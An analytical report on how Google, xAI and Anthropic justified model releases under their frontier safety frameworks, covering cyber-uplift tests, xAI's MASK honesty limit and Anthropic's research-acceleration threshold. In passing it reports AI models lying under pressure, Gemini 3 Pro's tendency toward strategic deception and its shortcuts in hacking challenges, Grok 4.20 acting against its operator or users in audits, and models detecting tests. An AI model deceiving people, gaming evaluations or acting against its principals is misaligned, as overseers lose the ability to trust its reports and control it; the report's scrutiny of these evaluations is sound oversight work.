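The critics held that a model is released once the public can use it, and Google's own wording supports them. Kavukcuoglu called the experimental version "our first 2.5 release", and the spokesperson said tests were conducted "before the model was released". *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of its cards, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released that model "as an experimental model only". So a model that never leaves the experimental stage may never get a card, however many people use it.

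The two sides agreed on the dates but disagreed about which one the promise applied from. Google kept the promise if it applied from general availability, but if it applied from public access, the framework results were three to six and a half weeks late.

The critics' definition suits the purpose of the promise better. The risk of misuse depends on who can use a model and what it can do, and calling the model experimental changes neither. Frequent new versions are a reason to publish short, dated results, as Google did in May when it added a column for the newest version to the card.

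Google could also have tested the model without releasing it publicly. It limited Deep Think, a mode for harder problems, to trusted testers while it carried out more safety evaluations, according to its May update, *Gemini 2.5: Our most intelligent models are getting even better*. The definition of a release matters more now that California's law ties a developer's report to deployment and the EU's code ties it to the date a model goes on the market.

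### An alert and a critical level

Google's framework defines a Critical Capability Level as the point at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds mitigations. Google also sets an alert threshold well below that level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google expects that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. If a model crosses the alert threshold, Google studies it more closely, tests more often and speeds up its work on mitigations.

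Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for a critical level called Cyber Uplift 1. A model reaches the level itself if its help cuts the overall cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with the AI tools of 2024.

The main test was a set of 48 hacking challenges from an outside vendor, covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection. In each one, the model had to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It could run commands and programs. In the tests for the technical report, it had between 30 and 50 attempts at each challenge. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded once. The easy challenges were at the level of a college student and the hard ones at the level of an experienced professional.

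| Model | Easy (of 8) | Medium (of 28) | Hard (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June results | 7 | 14 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August | 6 | 17 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November | – | – | 11 |

Google concluded each time that the model was below the critical level. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it argued that the hard challenges most resembled real attacks, and that the model still failed so many of them that it could not make an attack ten times cheaper.

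The inference is reasonable, though limited. If the parts of an attack that a model can't help with account for 30% of the cost, making everything else free would make the attack only about 3.3 times cheaper. To make it ten times cheaper, the model would have to help with parts that account for at least 90% of the cost.

But Google didn't say what share of the resources needed for an attack the failed challenges represented, or what score would have put the model at the critical level. In May, when the model had solved four of the hard challenges, Google wrote that it struggled with "most" of them. In June, when it had solved six, Google wrote "many". The conclusion didn't change, and outsiders can't tell whether solving eight would have changed it. Google also acknowledged that even partial automation could reduce the resources an attacker needs, so a model can help an attacker with a task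 it doesn't complete.

Readers learned only later how high Google had set the alert threshold for AI research. The May card gave the model's average performance as 10–30% of a human expert's in the text, and as 0.73 of a human-written solution in a table that Google had recalculated. In June, Google reported that the model's best attempts scored between 50% and 125% of the best expert solutions. This didn't trigger an alert because Google had set the threshold above human performance. Google's reason was that the tasks were short and needed little background, which made them unusually easy for AI. That may be a good reason, but a reader of the May card would probably have assumed that matching the experts was enough to trigger an alert.

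### The sentence that supports the release

In the May card, Google wrote that the newest version "does not reach the Cyber Uplift Level 1 CCL". This is the cybersecurity claim that supports the release, because the framework would have called for mitigations if it had been false. Version 2.0 of the framework, which Google DeepMind was using at the time, divides mitigations into security measures to prevent theft of the weights and deployment measures such as filters and misuse detection. Google made the same kind of claim about each of the other levels, and those claims support the release for the same reason.

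The sentence about the alert is incidental, because without an alert Google would have had less to do. But the alert means a reader should want more evidence for the other sentence. A rough test can show that a model is below a critical level if it is far below, but the test may not be precise enough once the model has used up the safety margin.

Google released Deep Think on 1 August 2025 and published the framework results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated the same day. The model had crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google hadn't yet determined whether it had reached the critical level. Google added mitigations and relied on an internal safety case to show that they addressed the risk. The release therefore depended on the safeguards, much as Claude Opus 4's had. Google later concluded that Deep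 Think had not reached the critical level.

### Gemini 3 Pro: a separate report

Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published the same month, Google tied its release decision directly to the finding that the model had reached no critical level. In line with the framework's criteria, it wrote, "we deemed Gemini 3 Pro was acceptable for deployment".

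The report contains much that the 2.5 cards lacked. It describes how Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, asking one or two experts per case what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. It gives the number of attempts and the tools the model could use, and includes excerpts in which the model seemed to realise it was in a test. It also discloses that Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 hard challenges it solved. Google counted both as solved because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

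Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, so Google could no longer argue that the model failed too many of them. Google relied instead on early results from 13 new challenges, each simulating a whole multi-stage attack. The model completed none of these from start to finish.

Harder tests were a sensible response, and Google said it had commissioned them because it expected the old ones to become too easy. But the new result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the critical level concerns how much the model helps an attacker, and a person can connect stages that the model can't connect by itself. Google had made a similar point about its older hacking tests. It considered them irrelevant to Cyber Uplift 1 because a model that failed them could still speed up a human in phases they didn't cover. The new set covers more phases, but Google didn't report how many stages the model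 completed in each attack, which would have helped readers judge how useful it would be to a person working with it.

Version 3 of the framework, from September 2025, also changed the rule from a tenfold cut in cost to enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The new test is closer to what people care about but much harder for an outsider to check. Under it, Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the weapons alert that Deep Think had set off under the old version. Google said the new framework was better calibrated to real harm. That may be true, but because the rule changed, readers can't take the missing alert as evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was less dangerous than Deep Think.

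Other parts of the report are still summaries. Google didn't name the outside testers and reported their findings in a few sentences for each area. Mowshowitz complained that this left readers nothing to verify, and suggested that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts on release day. Google also judged that its cybersecurity mitigations "substantially reduce the risk", without publishing a jailbreak success rate or any other measurement. If the model had reached the critical level, readers would have had little basis for thinking the safeguards were enough.

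In one of the more worrying findings, outside testers reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google replied that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, much as it had argued for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google regards this area as exploratory and has set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, so neither the finding nor the reply could have blocked the release under its framework.

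Separate safety reports did not immediately become routine. Google DeepMind promises on its *Frontier safety* page to publish full results in safety reports and summaries in model cards, but in July 2026 the page listed only the report for Gemini 3 Pro, although Google had also released Gemini 3.1 Pro by then.

### Gemini 4 Argon: access in stages

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to a group of trusted cyber defenders, with developers, businesses and consumers to follow. The defenders and Google's own teams would get a version without cybersecurity guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Google said it was still adjusting the guardrails for everyone else and was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release.

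*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October, the date Google also gives for the latest version of the model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is also dated October. The first outside users therefore got the model before the public could read the report, as in March 2025, but this time Google had chosen those users. The restricted release depends on vetting users and the wider release depends on guardrails, as with Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2.

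The report is much fuller than anything Google published for 2.5 Pro. It is 217 pages long, compared with 14 for the card, and covers the access programme, elicitation, outside testing and whether the model recognises when it is being tested. It also assesses the model against Tracked Capability Levels, which Google added to its framework in April 2026. According to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels call for assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. An alert threshold mainly called for more testing and preparation.

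Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length but found many scores impossible to interpret. He also suspected Google of switching between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. He wrote that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached several of the framework's thresholds. When one of these is a critical level, Google says it applies mitigations as though the model had reached it, so the release depends on whether those mitigations work.

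Google wrote in the card that its red teams' results in broader content-safety testing "satisfied required launch thresholds". If that were false, Google's own rule would apparently have stopped the launch, so the claim supports the release. Mowshowitz was not reassured by it, and readers cannot verify it without the thresholds or the scores.

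## Grok 4: a numerical rule for honesty

Google kept its launch thresholds for Gemini 4 Argon private, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published one of its own more than a year earlier. xAI's Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025 made deployment conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public test of whether a model lies under pressure (xAI, 2025). Within a week, xAI reported a dishonesty rate well over that limit for a model it had released.

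The rule was meant to address loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. The framework's only other numerical limit required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The framework also allowed exceptions for some kinds of release, on the grounds that the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

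### How MASK counts a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure honesty separately from accuracy. A model lies when it states something it believes is false, intending someone to accept it as true. If it repeats a falsehood that it believes, it is mistaken but not lying. The researchers published 1,000 of the benchmark's 1,500 items and kept 500 private to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones.

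Each item concerns a fact that testers can look up, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has four steps. The pressure in this example is invented.

1. Testers give the model a reason to say something false, without telling it to lie. Suppose its instructions make it the spokesman for a campaign that claims to have nearly ended poverty. A journalist asks whether more than 5% of Americans were poor in 2020.
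2. Testers separately ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure. For a yes-or-no fact, they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Some items skip this step because the instructions already contain the facts.
3. A second AI model reads each answer and records what it implies about the poverty rate. If an answer is vague, it records no position.
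4. A program compares the answer given under pressure with the belief.

| Answers without pressure | Answer to the journalist | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always above 5% | Below 5% | Lie |
| Always above 5% | Above 5% | Honest |
| Always above 5% | Talks about progress, gives no clear answer | Evasive, not a lie |
| Always below 5% | Below 5% | Honest but inaccurate |
| Inconsistent | Below 5% | No belief, not a lie |

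The dishonesty rate is the share of all items on which a model lied, so a model with a rate of 43% was not necessarily honest on the other 57%. xAI's older Grok 2 lied on 63% of items and was clearly honest on only 14%. The smallest Llama model in the study lied on 13%, but it was also honest on only 14%. On most items it either avoided the question or had no consistent belief to contradict.

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. That agreement is high enough for broad comparisons between models, but not for telling 49% from 51%.

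### The scores

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Distance from the 50% limit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | 7 points below | Told to be honest |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | 21.9 points above | Reminded of the safety policy |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | 3 points below | Not told to be honest |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | 13 points above | Not told to be honest |
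| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | 1 point below | Same system prompt as in the product |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | 4 points below | Same system prompt as in the product |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 April 2026 | 27% | 23 points below | Modified version of MASK |

Grok 4's score easily passes the test for a supporting claim because, if the true rate had been 55%, the rule would have forbidden deployment unless xAI invoked the escape clause. Readers can tell from the rule what figure would have changed the decision, whereas they had to guess with the 15-day estimate for Mythos 5.2.

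But the score can't have justified the original release under this rule. *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (Axios, 2025) reported the launch on 10 July. A week later, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) noted that there was still no system card. xAI dated both the card and the framework 20 August, about six weeks after the launch. Its February draft of the framework (xAI, 2025) covered only future models "not currently in development", and xAI later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4 around September 2024. The score therefore supports keeping Grok 4 on the market after 20 August.

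xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives a MASK result for the version sold to developers and businesses, but none for the version in the consumer apps. xAI obtained the result with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling the model to be honest. xAI reported that the prompt reduced lying but did not give the rate without it, so readers can't tell whether Grok 4 would have passed otherwise.

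xAI reported in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that adding a few sentences about truthfulness to the prompt cut the model's dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning on. The prompt it deployed with Grok 4 Fast had no such instruction, although xAI claimed elsewhere in the card to have put one in place, and its framework describes one as a safeguard.

### Over the limit

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) came out six days after the framework. xAI argued that the 71.9% rate raised no serious concerns because the model was for programming and few people would use it as a general assistant. In the same card, however, it justified running its usual tests by pointing out that people could use the model for general chat.

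The framework made no exception for coding models. Lies may matter less in a coding tool than in a source of news or advice, but they may also matter more, because programmers rely on a coding agent to report truthfully what it has changed.

Grok 4 Fast without reasoning also exceeded the limit, lying on 63% of items, and it still lied on 54% with the added sentences about truthfulness. xAI advised developers who needed truthful answers to turn reasoning on and add an honesty instruction. xAI did not mention the limit or invoke the escape clause in either card, and in both it concluded that the model posed a low risk of loss of control.

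Grok 4.1 barely passed with a score of 49%. The margin of error on 1,000 questions is about three points, so the true rate could have been above one half. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) credits honesty training with reducing the model's lying, but both versions of Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4.

### Why one half?

xAI gave no reason for choosing one half. The limit is less shocking than it sounds, because MASK's designers chose situations that tempt models to lie and kept items on which a model had actually done so. A rate of 43% doesn't mean that Grok 4 lies in 43% of ordinary conversations. But this also makes the limit arbitrary, since a set of harder or easier items would have moved every model's score.

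The limit was also easy to meet. Of the 32 models in Ren and colleagues' full results, only Grok 2 and DeepSeek-V3 lied on more than half the items. Because xAI dated the framework and the Grok 4 card the same day, outsiders can't tell whether the company chose the limit before or after seeing the 43% result.

The rule didn't specify the system prompt or how many times testers should try each item, and both can determine whether a model passes. OpenAI's GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of items when Ren and colleagues tried each one once. When they tried each item ten times and counted it if the model lied at least once, the rate rose to 63%, which would change the model's result from a pass to a fail.

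### Does MASK measure the right risk?

xAI's reason for using MASK was that a tendency to deceive may make loss of control more likely. This is plausible, since people supervise AI systems partly by relying on what the systems report. Ren and colleagues also found that models which ranked honest outcomes higher in a separate test of preferences tended to lie less on MASK. The benchmark therefore seems to pick up a general trait of the model.

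MASK scores are only weakly linked to the risk of losing control of a model, because MASK mostly counts lies told on someone else's behalf. The pressure to lie comes from an employer's instructions or a user's request, and one type of item tests whether the model will write disinformation when asked. Loss of control is more about a model deceiving the people in charge of it for ends of its own. A scheming model could refuse to write false press statements, score close to zero, and still lie to its developer about its own behaviour. It could also withhold information, which MASK doesn't count. An obedient model with no aims of its own could fail badly. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", which is a little too strong.

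Relying on a system prompt weakens the rule further. If a model passes because it was told to be honest, the result partly measures how well it follows instructions, and a model that is out of control no longer follows them. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI suggested that better instruction-following might explain the model's lower dishonesty rate, and found that it also made the model easier to misuse through the system prompt. When system prompts encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4.

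The same card has more direct evidence about loss of control. An automated auditor placed the model in detailed invented scenarios, including some where its operator was acting highly unethically, and recorded whether it took action against the operator without being asked. Grok 4.20 acted against xAI in 4% of the relevant scenarios, down from 12% for Grok 4, and against users in 14%, down from 23%. Its output expressed suspicion of a test in 9% of scenarios across all the audits, and xAI acknowledged that the true rate might be higher because some suspicion may go unstated.

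xAI's framework set no limit for any of these results. The 27% on MASK was therefore a supporting claim and the 4% was incidental, although a reader worried about loss of control should care more about the 4%. xAI also gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to audit for deception and scheming, but the card doesn't include their findings.

### The case for a crude number

The best argument for xAI's rule is that outsiders could see when the company broke it. A reader could tell that Grok Code Fast 1 was over the limit just by comparing two public documents, whereas the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about how to interpret OpenAI's framework. Most of MASK is public too, so other people can run it on a released model. A fixed number also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a bad result, that the result is acceptable.

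But being able to see the breach didn't prevent it, and xAI faced no obvious penalty in 2025. In January 2026, California began requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks. xAI (2025) had issued a new version of its framework in December to comply with the law, and it kept the honesty rule word for word. From January, a score over one half could have broken the law as well as company policy, although xAI could have relied on the escape clause, which it had also kept.

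xAI released Grok 4.20 under this version of the rule. Its score of 27% on a modified version of MASK met the limit by a much wider margin than any other Grok card's, but xAI didn't explain the modifications. It listed Grok 4 at 43% for comparison, the same figure it had published for the original test, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the change of test. xAI also released the model's multi-agent mode without showing that it met the rule. It reported no score for that mode because MASK replaces the system prompt, which interferes with the instructions each agent needs.

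Developers can also train for a public test. xAI trained its later models to be more honest, and readers can't tell how much of any improvement would carry over to situations unlike those in MASK. The 500 private items could help readers judge this, but xAI didn't report a separate score on them for any model from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20.

### The rule disappears

The xAI (2026) framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 no longer mentions MASK or the limit of one half, and it drops the exception for benefits. xAI may now release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin, after weighing all the available evidence.

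On paper, this rule addresses the risk more directly. It lets xAI consider sabotage tests or outside audits, and a good score on one weak benchmark isn't enough by itself. But the framework refers to thresholds and risk tiers without publishing figures for them, so outsiders can no longer tell from a score whether xAI has broken its rule. xAI could have kept the rule checkable by setting a public limit on a more relevant measure, such as how often a model acts against its developer, and specifying the test conditions.

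The company, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, still tests honesty. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) both include results on a version of MASK called MASK-Rectified. SpaceXAI published the Grok 4.6 card on 12 August 2026 and corrected its MASK result five days later. Under the old rule, readers could have checked whether the correction put the model over the limit.

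## Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2: judging whether AI speeds up AI research

xAI's honesty rule had a public number and a benchmark to measure it. Anthropic's rule on AI research also came to include a number, a doubling in the pace of progress, but no benchmark measures that directly. Through most of 2026 Anthropic made the same supporting claim about one new model after another: it had not automated AI research or greatly accelerated it. The main evidence changed from automated tests to a survey of staff and then to a trend line. In November, the company announced that it had met the threshold after all.

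The threshold is meant to warn of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if a model does much of the work on the next one, the next one arrives sooner and does even more of the work on its successor, so people have less time to check each model before it helps build another.

### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

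Under the policy Anthropic adopted in 2025, stronger requirements would have applied to a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or that would make AI development accelerate too fast. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that either finding would have led Anthropic to add new security protections. A model that could replace a researcher would also have needed the case about misaligned goals, which Claude Opus 4 had not needed.

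Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, shortly before version 3.0 replaced that policy. In later cards, the company assessed whether a model could fully automate Anthropic's AI research, or whether AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Rodriguez describes the second criterion as two years of progress in one. Anthropic planned to make its models much harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development, by the time it reached that point.

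The old threshold was whether a model could replace a researcher, and the new one is whether models double the whole company's pace of research. A model can be well below the first threshold and still above the second if it couldn't replace any researcher but made all of them fast enough to double the company's pace.

### Opus 4.6 and the end of the automated tests

A test can rule out a dangerous ability only while models do badly on it. Claude Opus 4 scored well below the limit on a set of research tasks in 2025, so the result was useful evidence. By the time of the Claude Opus 4.5 card later that year, every test of AI research ability was close to saturation, meaning the model scored too near the top for the test to be informative. The forum user wunan quoted the researcher Hjalmar Wijk's objection that Anthropic had given very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon.

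Saturation left Anthropic without the evidence it had used to say that a model couldn't do a researcher's job. It doesn't show that a model can do the job, because the tests consist of separate tasks with clear scores, whereas a researcher has to choose what to work on and keep a vague project going for weeks.

With Opus 4.6, most of the automated tests had reached this point, and Anthropic based its determination mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The survey asked whether three months of work on tools and scaffolding could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and in the final count, none of them thought so.

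Five of them had first answered differently. Three thought three months of work would probably be enough, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or were less optimistic on reflection.

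Checking odd answers is good practice, but following up only with people who said yes can lower the number of yeses and cannot raise it. Some of the 11 who said no may also have misunderstood the question. When Anthropic contacted the five who said yes, they knew which answer the company had found surprising.

The 16 also had a conflict of interest, because Anthropic employed them and a yes would have made the release of its new flagship harder to justify. But they used the model every day and knew better than any outside expert what an entry-level researcher at Anthropic does. That is a good reason to include staff in the evidence, but a weaker reason to base most of the determination on their answers, especially when the company could have added outside researchers or an anonymous vote.

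The sample was also small. Zero out of 16 is compatible with as many as 17% of similar staff believing the model could replace a researcher, by the arithmetic for tests with no failures. Even a unanimous survey of the whole company would only measure staff's beliefs, which could be wrong.

METR (2026) raised similar problems in its May review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which also relied on a staff survey. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

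METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence it had. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, and indicators that would give earlier warning.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but wrote that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. Under the falsity test, the survey's weakness is somewhat less serious for Opus 4.6 itself, because Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway and so had already done much of the work that a yes would have required.

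### Why a fourfold gain per person is not a fourfold gain in progress

Anthropic also asked staff how much more productive the models made them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the answers for Opus 4.6 as 2 times at the median and 2.5 times on average. For Claude Mythos Preview, a larger model from the spring, the average was 4 times. By October, staff using the most capable internal model put the figure at around 12 times, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

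The threshold of two concerns the company's progress, which depends on more than a researcher's own work. The first of these figures therefore doesn't meet it, although even that figure would seem to if read literally.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. People spend four weeks writing code, studying results and deciding what to try next, and six waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the people four times as productive, their four weeks shrink to one. The project then takes seven weeks, so research moves 10 ÷ 7 = 1.43 times as fast. Even if AI reduced the people's share to nothing, the six weeks of waiting would remain, so research could move at most 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 times as fast.

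The answer depends a lot on how the ten weeks divide:

| Gain in each person's productivity | Overall gain if people's work takes 4 of 10 weeks | Overall gain if it takes 7 of 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.25× | 1.54× |
| 4× | 1.43× | 2.11× |
| 12× | 1.58× | 2.79× |

The example is a little too strict, because researchers with more time can plan better experiments and run fewer useless ones, which would also cut the waiting. But the example shows how staff could honestly report a 12-fold gain at a company whose progress had barely doubled.

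The reports are also unreliable. In a METR experiment from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools. Returning programmers seemed to be 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR warned that the real gain could be much higher, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI, and that programmers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

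Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI had made them 3 times as fast at the median, but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. According to Todd, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, estimated the true gain in labour productivity from Mythos Preview at about 1.6 times, compared with the staff's estimate of 4 times.

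Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, pointed out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job (Kwa 2026). He still calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed.

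Only some of these errors favour Anthropic. Staff who overrate their productivity make the model look closer to the threshold than it is, which errs on the side of caution, but the model looks further away when staff are too quick to say that it couldn't replace a colleague.

### From a one-time jump to a steeper line

From Mythos Preview onwards, Anthropic had a measure that didn't depend on staff opinion. This measure, AECI, is Anthropic's adaptation of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Anthropic added benchmarks that aren't public. On a plot of model scores over time, a steeper line means faster progress.

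Claude models had followed a steady trend line until Mythos Preview came out above it. Anthropic argued that AI had not caused the jump. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said the models of the time had not helped significantly. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes Anthropic's admission that this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details would have helped competitors. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail.

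The interviews were also evidence about the past. Mythos Preview could not have helped with the research that produced it, so any effect it had on research would not appear in the scores until some months later.

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it still considered an overall speedup of more than a factor of 2 plausible.

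METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any estimate of this kind. Anthropic's public sentence may have matched its best guess, but it left out the uncertainty that readers most needed to know about.

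In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it did not confirm Anthropic's claim that those models were below the threshold, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it. METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

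Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that a model is below an early-warning threshold and that it presents little immediate danger. The threshold is meant to make the company prepare in time, so a model can be past it, and preparations can be due, while the immediate danger is still low.

The estimates in Anthropic's cards kept rising through the autumn. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the company put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in its September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in the card for the smaller Haiku 5.5. A lower bound of 1.5 can show that acceleration is happening, but a claim that it is below 2 needs an upper bound.

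### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). With the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, METR held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

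METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main calculation compared the slope of the AECI line before and after October 2025. The line was 1.9 times as steep after that date, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October.

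Other reasonable methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, some of the apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's scores catching up with its models' ability.

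Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further doubts from METR. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. However, automating more research tasks could speed progress up further.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers, but this estimate was again very uncertain. METR gave little weight to the staff's 12-fold estimates, which came from informal polls on Slack.

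The 80% matters because the threshold counts only acceleration attributable to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold. For AI alone to double the pace, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast as before. That figure is well within METR's interval, so this arithmetic supports only a tentative best guess that Anthropic was below the threshold in October.

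Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drove the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and risk giving other developers "a roadmap" to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

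The argument is somewhat persuasive here, because a faster race is the risk the threshold concerns. METR also disclosed its terms of access and identified the important evidence it couldn't discuss, which is more than most evaluators do. Still, the public can see METR's judgement on the 80% but little of the reasoning behind it.

### Three documents in six days

Anthropic dated the Mythos 5.2 card 9 November, four days after METR's report. In the card, the company determined that the model did not meet the AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it filed an amended prospectus for its stock market listing and said there that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go.

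METR's estimate differs from both:

| Document | What it covers | What acceleration means | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment, 5 November | Anthropic's models up to October, including unreleased ones | Faster gains on well-specified tasks than in March 2024 to October 2025, from any cause | About 2×, perhaps 1.3× to 3× |
| Mythos 5.2 card, 9 November | One released model | How far Anthropic's own use of that model speeds up its research | Below 2×, but uncertain |
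| Amended prospectus, 10 November | Overall progress and future models | A pace that Anthropic observes or expects | Threshold met |

Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, and METR's estimate also covers the newer Model 4. The scores METR used don't isolate the effect of either one, because a model's score reflects research that people did before it was finished, mostly with the help of older models. The 1.9 figure is therefore little direct evidence of how much Mythos 5.2 speeds up research once staff are using it. The effect could be smaller than the company-wide figure, since other models and other causes contributed to it, or larger, since Mythos 5.2 is better than the models that produced most of the trend.

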